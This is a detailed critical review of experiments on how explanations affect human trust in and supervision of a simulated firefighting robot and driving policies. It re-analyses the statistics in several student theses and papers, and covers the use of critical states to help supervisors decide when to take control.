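People who read the general sentences tended to trust the robot slightly more, like its explanations slightly more and override it slightly less. None of these differences is close to statistically significant. If the explanations were equally effective, chance alone would produce gaps at least this large between a third and a half of the time. The agreement between the four rows adds little evidence, because all four come from the same 40 people, and someone who trusts a robot is also likely to be satisfied with it and override it less.

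The direction of these differences is an inference, because Pandeva does not state which group came first in the calculation. Reversing the order would reverse every percentage in the last column. The background data make the order fairly clear. The thesis gives each group's education and gaming experience in percentages, along with W values of 218 and 176.5. Recalculating W from those percentages gives exactly these values with the baseline group first, but 182 and 223.5 with the global group first. The four outcome tests presumably used the same order.

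The thesis shows the trust and satisfaction scores only as box plots, but another student's thesis, *Explainable AI for Human Supervision over Firefighting Robots* (Pietroianu, 2024), gives averages for what is almost certainly the same baseline group. It describes 20 people with the same gender, age and gaming figures, although the education figures differ by one person. Their average scores were 5.37 out of 7 for capacity trust (standard deviation 0.74) and 3.89 out of 5 for satisfaction.

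Pietroianu also mentions collecting the baseline data first so that other studies could use them. If so, participants were not randomly assigned to explanations, and differences between the groups need more attention than usual. Pandeva compared the groups on seven background traits, found no significant differences and concluded that none of the traits needed to be controlled for.

That conclusion treats a non-significant difference as proof that the groups were balanced. The t-value for general trust in technology was 1.62, which with groups of this size means a gap of about half a standard deviation. This is larger than the differences in trust and satisfaction that the explanations might have caused. If the baseline group again came first in the calculation, its members were more trusting of technology in general than those who received the global explanations. Adjusting for this might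 have made the results favour the global explanations more strongly.

The moral trust result probably includes a missing score recorded as a zero. Pietroianu gives the baseline group an average moral trust of 5.05 and a lowest score of 0. Ibanez gives an average of 5.315, which matches the same data without one score of 0. That person probably ticked "Does Not Fit" for all eight moral items on the questionnaire. Pandeva's p-value is consistent with 20 people in each group, so this test seems to include the zero as well. Without that participant, and assuming nobody in the global group had the same problem, W is 163 out of 380 pairs, or 43%, and the p-value rises to about 0.46.

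The disagreement rate rests on even less information. In the baseline group, participants intervened 0.8 times on average, and the median was zero. The number of ties affects the p-value of a Wilcoxon test, and a p-value of 0.329 for a W of 230.5 implies that about 27 of the 40 participants had the same rate. That rate was almost certainly zero, so only about 13 participants ever overruled the robot, and the test mostly compares people who never did.

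It is also uncertain what the logged disagreement rate measured. Pandeva describes it as the number of times participants took a decision away from the robot. Pietroianu, working with the same software, divided all interventions by all allocations, including decisions that Brutus had already passed to the participant. Under either definition, a fall in the rate would not show that supervision had improved.

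### What 20 people per group can detect

If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, the W for capacity trust means that trust was about 0.27 standard deviations higher with the global explanations. Using the baseline group's standard deviation, this is 0.2 points on the scale from 0 to 7.

The number of people needed per group to detect a difference of d standard deviations is approximately

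n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the usual significance level of 0.05, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For d = 0.27, the formula gives about 215 people per group. For n = 20, it gives a d of about 0.9. The experiment could therefore reliably detect an effect of the robot's wording only if the wording raised the average capacity trust score by about two thirds of a point, which is a very large effect.

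If the true difference were 0.27, an experiment with 20 people per group would have only about a 13% chance of reaching significance, so most repetitions would show no significant effect even though the explanations worked. Wu says a session takes about half an hour, so testing 430 people would take about 215 hours, far more than a bachelor's project allows.

The approximate 95% confidence interval for capacity trust runs from a loss of 0.35 standard deviations to a gain of 0.9, so the global explanations could have lowered trust somewhat, made no difference or raised it a lot. Pandeva acknowledges that the sample may have been too small to reveal real differences, but draws firmer conclusions elsewhere. The thesis states that global explanations "had no effect at large", and the accompanying poster, *Influence of Global Explanations on Human Supervision & Trust in Agent*, calls them "as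 good as baseline explanations".

The data do not support either statement. To show that two explanations are equally good, a researcher must decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. This study did not rule out a gain of half a standard deviation, which may be large enough to matter.

### Possible reasons for the similar scores

Pandeva suggests that participants judged Brutus by its behaviour. The robot often acted on its own, did so competently and never tried anything unethical, so people may have trusted it whatever it wrote in the chat. Verhagen and colleagues interpret the high trust scores in their own experiment the same way. This explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it, because neither varied how well the robot performed.

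A reliable robot also limits how much a good explanation can improve supervision. If Brutus rarely gives people a reason to intervene, those who understand it perfectly should mostly leave it alone, and so will those who have stopped paying attention. A test of whether general rules improve supervision would need a robot that makes mistakes people could anticipate from those rules. For example, the robot might make a decision about a victim near the fire that most people would want to make themselves. Participants who knew the 36-minute cut-off could then watch for such cases.

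High scores in the baseline group explain the results better for some measures than for others. Average capacity trust was 1.6 points below the maximum, or about two standard deviations, so it had room to rise, and satisfaction had similar room. Moral trust had less, because half the baseline group scored 6 or more out of 7. The disagreement rate could barely fall, since it was already zero for most people.

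Pandeva suggests that the participants, who were young and educated, may have answered too similarly to show a difference. This argument is weaker, because less variation within groups normally makes a difference between them easier to detect. The narrow sample is more of a problem for applying the results to other people. Students used to percentages and computer games may handle a line like "76.92% of cases" quite differently from an experienced fire commander.

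Pandeva considers the baseline explanation rich and informative, perhaps so good that general rules had little to add, and suggests using a simpler local explanation in future studies. Ibanez gives an example of one, with the same message about the victim, the sensitivity and the allocation but no chart of feature contributions. However, Verhagen and colleagues later compared messages with and without such a chart and found no significant difference in trust or in how often people accepted the robot's allocations. The chart may therefore have strengthened the baseline less than it seemed to, at least on those measures.

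The wording of the general sentences is at least as likely a cause. They left out the time remaining, gave percentages that may not have matched the task, and in one case supported the opposite of what the robot had just done. Pandeva proposes trying other ways of generating global explanations, other thresholds and more varied participants. The thesis also compares its result with two studies of prediction models. One found no preference for local over global explanations, and the other favoured global ones. Neither study involved supervising a robot, and neither can show how participants would have done if they had seen the actual cut-offs of 45 and 36 minutes.

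## The same rescue task with other kinds of explanation

The null result for general rules would be easier to interpret if another kind of explanation had clearly changed trust or supervision in the same simulation, because that would show that such an effect can be measured there. If no explanation changed either, the cause might be the reliable robot, the questionnaires or the small groups rather than the general rules. Four other Delft students tested different explanations in 2024, and Verhagen and colleagues followed with a larger experiment.

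### Four more student theses

Each student compared 20 people who received a new kind of explanation with 20 who received the baseline messages and bar charts. Pietroianu replaced the chart with text containing the same information. In *The influence of on-demand explanations on human trust*, Negrilă (2024) hid the chart behind an "Extra info" button. Ibanez shortened the messages and simplified the charts as the same kind of decision came up again. Wu added a contrastive explanation, which describes how the situation would have to differ for the other party to make the decision.

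Three of the theses give group averages:

| Explanation | Capacity trust (0–7) | Moral trust (0–7) | Satisfaction (1–5) | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline with chart | 5.38 | 5.05 | 3.89 | 6% |
| Text instead of chart | 5.89 | 5.73 | 4.08 | 8% |
| Gradually shortened | 5.53 | 5.73 | 3.82 | 3% |
| Contrastive | 5.82 | 5.39 | 3.59 | 2% |

Without the zero that is probably a missing answer, the baseline for moral trust is 5.32.

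Pietroianu concludes that text can enhance trust, but does not test whether the differences are statistically significant. A t-test on the published averages gives a p-value of about 0.03 for capacity trust. However, 14 of the 20 people who read text had a bachelor's or master's degree, compared with 3 of the 20 who saw charts. The text group also started with almost half a standard deviation more trust in technology in general. Pietroianu acknowledges both problems and considered adjusting for them, but ran out of time.

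The contrastive messages come closest to a general rule. Wu's software searched for the closest combination of features that would have given the decision to the other party. For example, in the case of the critically injured victim far from the fire, the robot would have kept the decision if more than about 45 minutes had remained. A participant who read this would learn one of the cut-offs missing from Pandeva's percentages.

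Wu reports that these messages raised capacity trust (p = 0.029), the only significant effect on trust in any of the five theses. But the p-value does not fit the design. Wu's figures match a test for paired scores, such as one person's ratings before and after an event, and the two groups in this study contained different people. For the disagreement rate, Wu gives a W of 11 and a p-value of 0.092. In a test of two separate groups of 20, a W of 11 would mean that one group scored higher in only 11 of the 400 possible pairings between the groups, and the p-value would be far below 0.001.

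The trust test also seems to have been one-sided, counting only a rise as evidence. A two-sided t-test for separate groups, based on Wu's averages, gives a p-value of about 0.06. The one-sided approach also hid a fall in satisfaction from 3.89 to 3.59. Wu reports a p-value of 0.97 for this change, but the two-sided value is again about 0.06. The evidence that contrastive explanations lowered satisfaction is therefore about as strong as the evidence that they raised trust in the robot.

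The other two theses found no significant differences. In Ibanez's thesis, the p-values ranged from 0.25 to 0.75. Ibanez calls the later messages "more abstract", but they were only shorter and did not state general rules. Participants may not have seen the shortest ones. For the choice between rescuing victims and fighting fires, the two shortest versions were set to appear only after participants had already faced that choice four and six times. The published version of the task includes this choice only four times, so if the student version did too, nobody saw either message.

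In Negrilă's experiment, neither trust nor satisfaction differed significantly between people who always saw the chart and people who had to ask for it. The poster also reports only a low correlation between how often people pressed the button and how much they trusted the robot. Negrilă suggests the charts may have overloaded people with information.

The students also interpreted changes in the disagreement rate in opposite ways. People who read text overrode the robot slightly more often than the baseline group, which Pietroianu sees as a sign of vigilance. People who read contrastive explanations overrode it less often, which Wu suggests may reflect better understanding. Neither student knew which overrides were justified, so either interpretation could be right.

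### One baseline group for several theses

The baseline groups in these theses are almost certainly the same 20 people. Pietroianu, Wu and Ibanez report average capacity trust of 5.37, 5.38 and 5.378, and all three give a disagreement rate of 0.06. Pietroianu and Wu also report the same baseline averages for willingness to take risks (3.62), trust in technology (3.80) and utilitarian views (2.89). Their standard deviations differ only by as much as one would expect if Pietroianu divided by 20 and Wu by 19. Pandeva's baseline group matches too. Negrilă's poster lists no averages, but its baseline group also had 20 people and was probably the same one.

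If so, the five theses, including Pandeva's, involved about 120 people rather than 200. More importantly, anything unusual about the baseline group would affect all five comparisons. If those 20 people happened to be less trusting than most, every new explanation would seem to increase trust.

Capacity trust was higher than in the baseline group with text, shortened messages, contrastive explanations and, apparently, general rules. All four comparisons use the same baseline group, so even if no explanation had any effect, that group would come last out of the five one time in five by chance, and all four differences would favour the new explanation. With four independent experiments, that would happen only one time in 16.

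The five theses also tested four measures each, so one p-value below 0.05 among the twenty comparisons would be unsurprising even if none of the explanations had any effect.

Wu and Ibanez both say they assigned participants at random, which is hard to reconcile with a shared baseline group. Wu recruited through personal connections, and Ibanez through social media and university channels, so some of the differences between groups may reflect whom each student recruited. The theses give five rough comparisons with one small group, so they cannot show whether general rules work better or worse than the alternatives.

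### Two robots and three explanations

Verhagen and colleagues designed a stronger test. They recruited 72 people, mostly aged 25 to 34 and highly educated, and had each of them supervise two robots in two burning buildings. One robot passed 19% of decisions to the participant and made the rest itself, while the other passed on 71%. The researchers varied the robots' names and the order of the robots and buildings, and registered their hypotheses in advance.

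Each participant received one of three explanations whenever a robot allocated a decision. All three gave the situation, the options, the predicted moral sensitivity and who would decide. One gave only this information, which makes it the simpler baseline that Pandeva and Ibanez had wanted. Another added a chart of how much each feature contributed to the predicted sensitivity. The third added possible good and bad consequences of both options. In this simulation, for example, falling iron can block the exit if the fire is put out before a victim is evacuated, and the fire can spread if the victim is evacuated first.

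| Outcome | Effect of the explanation | Effect of the robot's autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity trust | Not significant (p = 0.25) | Not significant (p = 0.34) |
| Moral trust | Not significant (p = 0.26) | Higher for the less autonomous robot (p < 0.005) |
| Stated agreement with who decides | Not significant | Higher for the less autonomous robot (p < 0.01) |
| Share of allocations left alone | Lower with consequences (p < 0.05) | Higher for the less autonomous robot (p < 0.0001) |
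| Score for meaningful human control | Not significant (p = 0.17) | Higher for the less autonomous robot (p < 0.05) |

Verhagen and colleagues had predicted that listing consequences would lower trust in the more autonomous robot, because the other two explanations might leave people trusting it too much. The null result for trust therefore means that the study did not find the fall they expected.

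They conclude that once a robot provides basic information, further explanation does not significantly increase trust, and that the robot's behaviour matters more. Both robots worked reliably, and most participants rescued every victim.

The comparison between behaviour and explanations is not quite fair, however, because every participant met both robots but saw only one kind of explanation, which makes an effect of autonomy easier to detect. With about 24 people per explanation, the sample-size formula used for Pandeva's study gives a detectable difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, or slightly less because everyone rated two robots. Autonomy changed moral trust by only 0.37 points, about a third of a standard deviation, and the experiment would probably have missed an effect of explanations of that size.

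An earlier rescue experiment suggests that the effect of an explanation also depends on what it is compared with. Verhagen's dissertation summarises a study in which 72 people worked with a virtual agent that was silent, disclosed information, explained it, or adapted what it communicated. Disclosing and explaining information led to higher trust and better understanding, with no evidence of a higher workload, and people also relied more on an agent that gave explanations. The task differed from the one in the firefighting experiments, so the results are not directly comparable, but none of those experiments included a silent robot. The first few facts about what a robot is doing may increase trust considerably, while adding a chart or a general sentence makes little further difference.

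### Why listing consequences led to more overrides

Participants accepted significantly fewer of the robots' allocations when they read about consequences than when they saw either the chart or the message with nothing extra (F = 3.81, p < 0.05 for the overall effect of explanation). A closer analysis showed that the drop came from people making more decisions themselves rather than handing more back to the robot. Yet when Verhagen and colleagues asked participants how far they agreed with the allocations and felt comfortable with them, the answers did not differ significantly between explanations.

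The effect is small, at 0.086 on a scale from 0 (no association between explanation and behaviour) to 1 (a perfect association). The closer analysis counted roughly 1,900 individual decisions from 72 people. These decisions are not independent, because someone who likes being in charge will override a robot many times, so the very low p-values in that analysis (below 0.0001 overall) exaggerate the evidence. The main result does not have this problem, because it compares one agreement rate per participant for each robot.

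Verhagen and colleagues think explaining consequences reminds people of their responsibility for what happens next. They also suggest that this explanation helps people calibrate their trust, because participants who received it while supervising the more autonomous robot overrode the robot more often as moral sensitivity rose above 4.1. The override rate stayed flat with the other two explanations.

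The interviews weakly support this reading. Among the 22 people interviewed, those who had read about consequences cited control and responsibility five times as a reason for overriding. Those who had seen the chart did so four times, and those who had received nothing extra never did. These counts differ mainly between people who received extra information and people who didn't, whereas the override rate for consequences differed from the rates for both other explanations.

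There are at least two other explanations. A list of what could go wrong may prompt people to act whether or not the robot is about to make a mistake. It may also make overriding the robot easier, because someone who takes over a decision has to choose between the options. A list of their advantages and disadvantages helps with that choice, while a chart about moral sensitivity does not.

If the list improved judgement, overrides should increase only where they are warranted. If it only prompted people to act, they should increase everywhere. The data show some of both. Overrides were more common when people saw the consequences at most levels of sensitivity, including low ones, but the difference was larger for the most sensitive decisions that the more autonomous robot kept. This pattern comes from an exploratory chart without a significance test. Its groups average 25 decisions and the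 smallest has 12, so one override there changes the rate by about eight percentage points.

If people clearly took over more often as sensitivity rose, that would show they took over the decisions they cared about most, which may be what a designer wants for moral reasons. It would not prove that they chose better than the robot.

More intervention may also have had a drawback. With explanations of consequences, the participant's experience of control was the weakest component of the control score in 24% of cases, against 16% or 17% with the other explanations. The timing of interventions was the weakest component in 4% of cases, against 10% and 16%. Verhagen and colleagues suggest that taking over more decisions was mentally demanding, and that training could help. They did not test the differences in these percentages for significance, and the total control score did not differ significantly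 between explanations.

### What participants missed

Verhagen and colleagues thought participants should override the more autonomous robot whenever it kept a decision with a sensitivity of at least 4.2 for itself. On average, participants did so in only 27% of these cases. The researchers take this as a sign that people struggled to act on their responsibility, and recommend that robots involve people more from the start.

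The 4.2 threshold reflects how comfortable survey respondents were, so the 73% figure is not the share of the robot's mistakes that people missed. Just above the threshold, the average respondent was only slightly uncomfortable, and many were presumably still comfortable, so leaving such a decision to a competent robot may be reasonable. People also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, so some intervened often while others hardly ever did.

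The other figure is more relevant to global explanations. After supervising both robots, only 53% of participants (38 of 72) noticed the difference between them, although every message stated who would decide and how sensitive the decision was. Of about 13 decisions in a session, one robot passed about nine to the participant and the other passed two or three.

People therefore do not reliably work out a robot's overall strategy by watching it, even when each message contains a clue. This is the best evidence in these experiments that people could learn something from a global explanation. Half of the participants missed information that could have been given in one sentence at the start, such as "I make every decision with a sensitivity of up to 5 myself". Local explanations did not make the strategy obvious. One participant who received nothing extra did not understand how the robot calculated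 sensitivity, and so judged each situation separately.

Participants answered an open question about differences between the robots, so some may have sensed a difference without mentioning it. Moral trust was higher for the less autonomous robot, so the difference influenced at least some people's opinions. It is also unknown whether those who noticed the difference supervised better, since someone could know how many decisions a robot makes on its own without knowing which ones to take over.

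The low figure also weakens Verhagen and colleagues' conclusion that people prefer more involvement. They base it partly on the 58% of people who noticed the difference and preferred the less autonomous robot (22 of 38). Another 11 preferred the more autonomous robot, and 5 had no preference. If the 33 people with a preference had chosen at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time. The higher agreement and moral trust for the less autonomous robot are stronger evidence, although some of the difference in agreement was inevitable because that robot made only the less sensitive decisions itself.

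### Global explanations and the problem of time

Verhagen and colleagues suggest adding global explanations to their local ones in future work. Verhagen's dissertation, defended in April 2026, does not include such a test among the findings in its concluding chapter. In its newest experiment, 26 people without firefighting experience watched videos of two robots. One was remote-controlled, while the other suggested where to search next, explained its suggestions and drove there by itself. Trust did not differ significantly (p = 0.43), but workload, awareness of the situation and usability all favoured remote control. Because the second robot both explained more and did more by itself, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the explanations. The explanations also concerned individual destinations rather than the robot's overall strategy.

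Researchers who run future tests will have to decide when people should read the general rules. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) studied seven health professionals who assigned simulated pandemic patients to intensive care, a hospital ward or home. The professionals worked with three versions of an AI agent. One gave advice, one divided the decisions between itself and the human, and one made every decision alone. All three offered explanations, but the professionals made little use of them because new patients kept arriving. One said, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients."

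Afterwards, they still considered the explanations useful. They could have been polite, or the explanations may have come at the wrong time. Several professionals suggested replacing the text with visuals, whereas Pietroianu's participants rated text slightly higher than charts. Explanations are of limited use to supervisors who cannot act on them, and the professionals liked being able to overrule the agent that divided the work. They said this added to their sense of control, and they felt uncomfortable with the agent that did not allow it.

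The study also contains something close to a global explanation. Before working with the last two agents, the professionals answered questions about whether to prioritize patients by age, profession, gender or family situation, and their answers became part of the agent's rules. They therefore knew something about its general policy in advance. When the agent divided the work, everyone who tried it said they trusted its decisions, and one explained that these reflected the values given in the questionnaire. Two relied on the agent and concentrated on their own patients. Others felt they had to monitor every patient, partly because the agent could fill the last intensive-care bed.

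Knowing the rules beforehand may have built trust without taking up time during the task, but it may also have given some people a reason to stop checking. Van der Waa and colleagues intended the study to be exploratory, and it cannot separate these possibilities. Everyone used the agents in the same order and answered the questionnaire before working with the last two. People may also trust rules more readily when they have helped to write them.

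## Showing a driving policy's critical states

Comparing systems of different quality makes it easier to tell whether advance knowledge improves supervision or merely reassures people. Huang and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, asked people when they would take control from a better and a worse driving policy. Participants who had first seen how the policies acted in a few decisive situations were more willing to take over from the worse one. Those who had instead seen a minute of driving, or randomly chosen situations, did not distinguish significantly between the two. The experiment is an early positive result about supervision as well as people's opinions of a robot.

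### Which states count as critical

In most states, a robot's next action hardly matters. A car on an empty highway can drift slightly to one side and still arrive safely. But if a car in front brakes hard, only a few responses avoid a crash. Huang and colleagues call a state critical when the choice of action matters this much, and argue that for most tasks, a few such states capture the essence of a policy.

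To find them, they use action values. Many learning programs build up an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward from taking action a in state s and choosing well afterwards. A state is critical if the best action is worth much more than the average action:

max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t

The maximum and the average cover all the available actions, and t is a threshold that the researcher chooses. Suppose t is 3 and a car can keep straight, steer left or steer right. With invented action values, the calculation looks like this:

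| Situation | Keep straight | Steer left | Steer right | Average | Best minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 10 | 9 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Slow car ahead, left lane free | 1 | 10 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Ladder lying on the road | 10 | 9 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 0.5 |

Only the slow car makes the state critical. The ladder should too, but the values are the policy's own estimates, and this policy never learned that ladders are dangerous. A list of its critical states would therefore omit the ladder, and the omission could alert an attentive supervisor to the flaw.

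The formula picks out states with few good actions, so it can miss states where only a few actions are disastrous. If 19 of 20 steering angles were worth 10 and the last, straight into a barrier, were worth −30, the average would be 8. That is only 2 below the best value, so the state would not count as critical.

Huang and colleagues also define critical states without using action values, as states where the policy's choice has low entropy, meaning it picks nearly the same action every time. This works only if the policy acts randomly wherever the choice is unimportant. Ordinary training can produce a policy that always picks the same action in a given state, which would make every state look critical, so they used a training method that rewards randomness as well as good results. They still found the action-value formula more reliable, because a policy can exploit quirks of its environment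 to earn the reward for randomness.

### How a supervisor could use them

A self-driving car's critical states might be a red light, a pedestrian on a crosswalk and an empty crosswalk, with the car stopping at all three. One person who sees these examples might refuse to ride in the car, because stopping at an empty crosswalk is a mistake. Another might accept the ride but watch for pedestrians crossing elsewhere, since none of the examples shows one.

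During the ride, the supervisor compares each situation with the examples. If the choice of action doesn't matter, the supervisor has no reason to step in. If it matters and the car did the right thing in a similar example, the supervisor can leave the car alone. If it matters and no example resembles it, the supervisor should take control immediately. Someone who had not seen the examples could not tell whether the car had learned to handle a given situation.

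The advice to take over suits the policies in this study especially well. Their training encouraged them to act randomly when they estimated that their options were nearly equal in value, so a car with the values in the table might steer in any direction when it reaches the ladder. A policy trained differently might still act correctly in a state it had failed to recognize as critical, because its usual action happened to be the right one.

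Noticing which situations are absent is difficult. A display of ten states leaves out most of those the formula identifies, so a missing example does not prove that the policy has missed the situation. Supervisors must also decide which other situations each example represents, such as whether a pedestrian on a crosswalk stands for a cyclist too. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* suggests that people do not always decide this in the same way. Its experiment with 147 people compared two models of how people predict an agent's actions. In one, they work out the agent's goal and plan as it would, and in the other, they expect it to repeat what it did in similar states. Which model fitted better depended on the task, so the same examples could lead people to different conclusions in different settings.

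### Pong: people noticed wrong moves more than missing states

To test how people interpret critical states, Huang and colleagues recruited 72 paid online participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk and divided them into six groups of about 12. Five groups saw sets of critical states from Pong that the researchers had assembled by hand, with at most one error per set. The sixth group saw no states and learned only that the policy "wins in 95% of cases". Everyone then said whether they would take control in each of six scenes. Participants generally agreed that two of these scenes were critical.

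| What participants saw | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct critical states | Almost half still took control in a critical scene |
| A wrong move in a critical state | Much lower ratings than with the correct set (p < 0.0001) and more take-overs |
| A critical state missing | No significant fall in ratings, and a weak tendency to take control more often (p = 0.11) |
| An unnecessary state included, in a mild or an obvious version | No significant fall in ratings, and the same weak tendency |
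| The win rate only | A tendency to take control more often than with the correct set |

Seeing the policy make a wrong move sharply lowered participants' trust in it and their willingness to deploy it, and made them more likely to think it needed help. But any clip of a blunder might have had the same effect, because people can recognise one without the idea of critical states. The missing state tests the method better, because only there did participants have to infer a weakness from something they had not seen. The evidence that they did so is weak. With 12 people per group, an experiment can reliably detect only differences of at least about 1.1 standard deviations, so a useful effect could easily have gone unnoticed. Huang and colleagues suggest that people gave the policy the benefit of the doubt because Pong is so simple.

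Participants who saw the policy make a wrong move took control significantly more often in one of the two critical scenes (p = 0.05), but also in a scene where the policy's move barely mattered (p < 0.01). They may have concluded that the policy was bad in general, without working out where it would fail.

Participants also often took control after seeing correct examples, which is a problem. They had seen the policy make the right move in states similar to both critical scenes, so they did not need to take control there. However, they had just been asked which of the same scenes were critical, and some may have treated the question about taking control as the same question.

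### Two driving policies with similar crash rates

The main experiment used two learned policies that steered a car past slower traffic on a simulated highway seen from above. The better policy had trained for 10,000 rounds and crashed about once every 700 time steps. The worse one had trained for 3,000 rounds and crashed about once every 640, or 9% more often. These rates understate the difference in skill, because the car could only steer, not brake, and so could not avoid every crash. The worse policy failed in a few simple traffic situations that the better one had mastered.

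Huang and colleagues ran each policy for 10,000 time steps and kept the most critical tenth of the states. They grouped these into ten clusters of similar situations, so that the display would not show ten versions of the same near-collision, and chose the most critical state from each cluster. The worse policy's examples were simpler on average, and two showed states that should not have been critical.

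The 60 participants, again from Mechanical Turk, were in three groups of 20. One group saw the ten critical states of each policy, another saw a one-minute clip of each policy, and the third saw how each policy acted in random states. Everyone then rated, on a five-point scale, how likely they would be to take control from each policy in nine scenes, seven of them critical.

| Comparison | Test result | p-value |
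|---|---|---|
| Readiness to take control, between the three groups | F(2, 57) = 5.57 | 0.006 |
| Whether the gap between policies differed between the groups (take-over ratings) | F(2, 777) = 5.30 | 0.005 |
| Worse policy against better, critical-states group only (take-over ratings) | Follow-up test | 0.001 |
| Whether the gap between policies differed between the groups (trust ratings) | F(2, 57) = 2.37 | 0.1 |

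F measures the size of the differences being tested relative to the remaining variation in the answers, so a larger F is stronger evidence of a real difference. Across the seven critical scenes, people who had seen critical states were less inclined to take over from either policy than people in the other groups. They were also the only group significantly more inclined to take over from the worse policy than from the better one.

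The random-states group saw examples of each policy's behaviour too, so the choice of examples must have mattered. The critical-states group also agreed more with the better policy's critical states (p = 0.01), which suggests that they noticed something wrong with the other policy's examples.

### Were the take-overs in the right places?

The worse policy failed in at least two of the seven critical scenes, yet people who had seen its critical states were generally less inclined to take control from it than people who had seen the clip or the random states. In those two scenes, seeing the critical states may have reassured people who should have taken control.

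The main test combined all seven scenes, so it shows that people distinguished between the policies, but not that they knew where the worse one would fail. A participant who took over from the worse policy in the scenes it could handle, and left it alone in the two it could not, would still have contributed to the positive result. The experiment is therefore good evidence that critical states help people decide which of two policies needs closer supervision, but much weaker evidence that they help people decide when to take over.

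The contrast between take-over ratings and stated trust may also partly reflect how they were measured. Both came from five-point scales, and no participant drove. Each participant gave one trust rating per policy but seven take-over ratings, and averaging over more answers makes a real difference easier to detect. The take-over questions were also more specific. Trust ratings leaned towards the better policy too, so the trust measure may have been too coarse to detect the same change.

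The analysis counted all 840 answers separately, 14 from each of the 60 participants, as can be seen from the 777 in F(2, 777). It allowed for some participants being more willing than others to take control, but apparently not for some distinguishing the policies more sharply than others. If participants differed in this second way, which seems likely, the p-value of 0.005 is too small.

Huang and colleagues also tested only one pair of policies. Two of the worse policy's ten critical states happened to be unreasonable, but another badly trained policy might have ten that look sensible. They chose the test scenes themselves and included situations in which the worse policy fails. Most adults know enough about driving to judge whether a state is critical, but they may not know enough about more complex tasks.

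### Later tests in familiar and unfamiliar places

No one seems to have directly replicated the driving experiment. Watkins, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining robot policies*, report that critical states help people understand a policy more quickly when there are many possible states. The ten researchers include all four from the driving study, so this is not independent confirmation. But they also found that if a robot will work in conditions that differ from its training, showing people states the robot would not normally visit is more effective.

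Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, show that critical states can work badly in unfamiliar conditions. They trained an agent to reach a goal in a simple grid of four rooms, always starting in the same room. Participants watched ten clips of the agent, then saw it start in a different room, where it usually failed. For each of ten questions, they had to pick the agent's real behaviour from three videos.

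| Clips participants had seen | Correct choices (10 people per group) |
|---|---|
| Random | 4% |
| Containing critical states | 15% |
| Starting from a wide range of places | 36% |
| Guessing | 33% |

People who had seen critical states did much worse than chance. None of their clips showed the agent in the new room, and one of the wrong answers showed an agent that always succeeded. They had watched the agent do well ten times, so many probably chose that answer. Frost and colleagues observed that people often assume an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere.

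People seem to have found the clips reassuring, even though the lack of any example from the new room should have been a warning by the logic of critical states. People also responded weakly to missing states in Pong. Together, these results suggest that people learn more readily from what a display shows than from what it leaves out.

The failure is limited evidence against showing critical states. The groups were tiny, and Frost and colleagues selected critical states by low entropy, the definition that the Berkeley researchers had found less reliable. On a second task, predicting whether the agent would succeed, the three groups scored 63%, 64% and 69%, with no significant difference. Even the online participants who saw the most varied clips barely beat guessing on the first task, so the format itself may have been hard for all of them.

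Another way to deal with missing states is to start from the human's list of critical states. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) designed a kind of driving test for robots. One version finds the states that are critical according to the human's goals and checks what the robot would do in each. A robot that has never learned about ladders would have to answer a question about one. In simulated grids, however, this version included many redundant questions, needed more questions than rival tests and worked well only with a carefully chosen threshold. It also requires someone to express the human's goals as a numerical reward.

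*A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) combined critical states with other information. Its software draws a policy as a diagram of labelled situations joined by arrows and marks the critical situations. People using it correctly identified an agent's situation and next action 80% of the time, compared with 10% for the next best type of diagram. The diagrams differed in much more than the critical labels, so the labels may have contributed little to this result. The test also measured how well people understood the agent, not whether they would take over from it.

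### From briefing supervisors to alerting them

Researchers have increasingly used critical states while a system is running, or to train it, instead of showing them to supervisors in advance. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to tell an overseer which moments deserve attention. They regard differences between action values as unproven shortcuts, and define the true criticality of a moment by what a mistake would cost:

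criticality = expected reward under the policy − expected reward if the next n actions are random

A value of 0.5 in Pong means that n random moves would lose the agent half a point on average. Calculating this requires many simulations, which take too long during live operation. Grushin and colleagues therefore measured how well a quicker measure, the difference between the best and worst actions, predicts it. This measure is similar to the Berkeley formula.

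In Pong, the relationship was weak. One agent won by nearly the maximum score, yet the shortcut underestimated the importance of some situations. Huang and colleagues had left open whether people should trust a policy that performs well but has the wrong critical states. They suspected that people should not, because such a policy probably hasn't properly learned the task and will fail in new situations. The Pong agent shows that a policy can play excellently and still have misleading importance scores, but Grushin and colleagues did not test it in unfamiliar conditions, so Huang and colleagues could still be right.

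Converting the shortcut into a safety margin made it more useful. The margin is a cautious estimate of how many random actions the agent can survive before it loses more than a chosen amount. In the shooting game Beamrider, 47% of an agent's losses fell in the 5% of moments with the smallest margins, so an overseer who watched only those moments might prevent up to about half the losses. The study had no human participants, so it did not test whether a person could react in time or would play better than the agent.

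In Menkes and colleagues' 2025 model, each take-over has a fixed cost and gives the human control for a set number of steps, so it is worthwhile only if the human would gain more than that cost in that time. A critical state shows that the choice of action matters, but not that the human would choose better than the policy. Their driving experiment continues the Berkeley approach of briefing people in advance, but it had no critical-states group and its take-overs were also hypothetical.

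Researchers also use the idea of critical states to train language-model agents. In *CARL*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied agents that answer questions by searching the web. They repeatedly changed the agent's action at each of 294 points. The change made almost no difference to the result at more than half of these points, while about 10% were highly critical. By concentrating training on critical points, they achieved better accuracy than a standard method while updating the model on 72% fewer actions.

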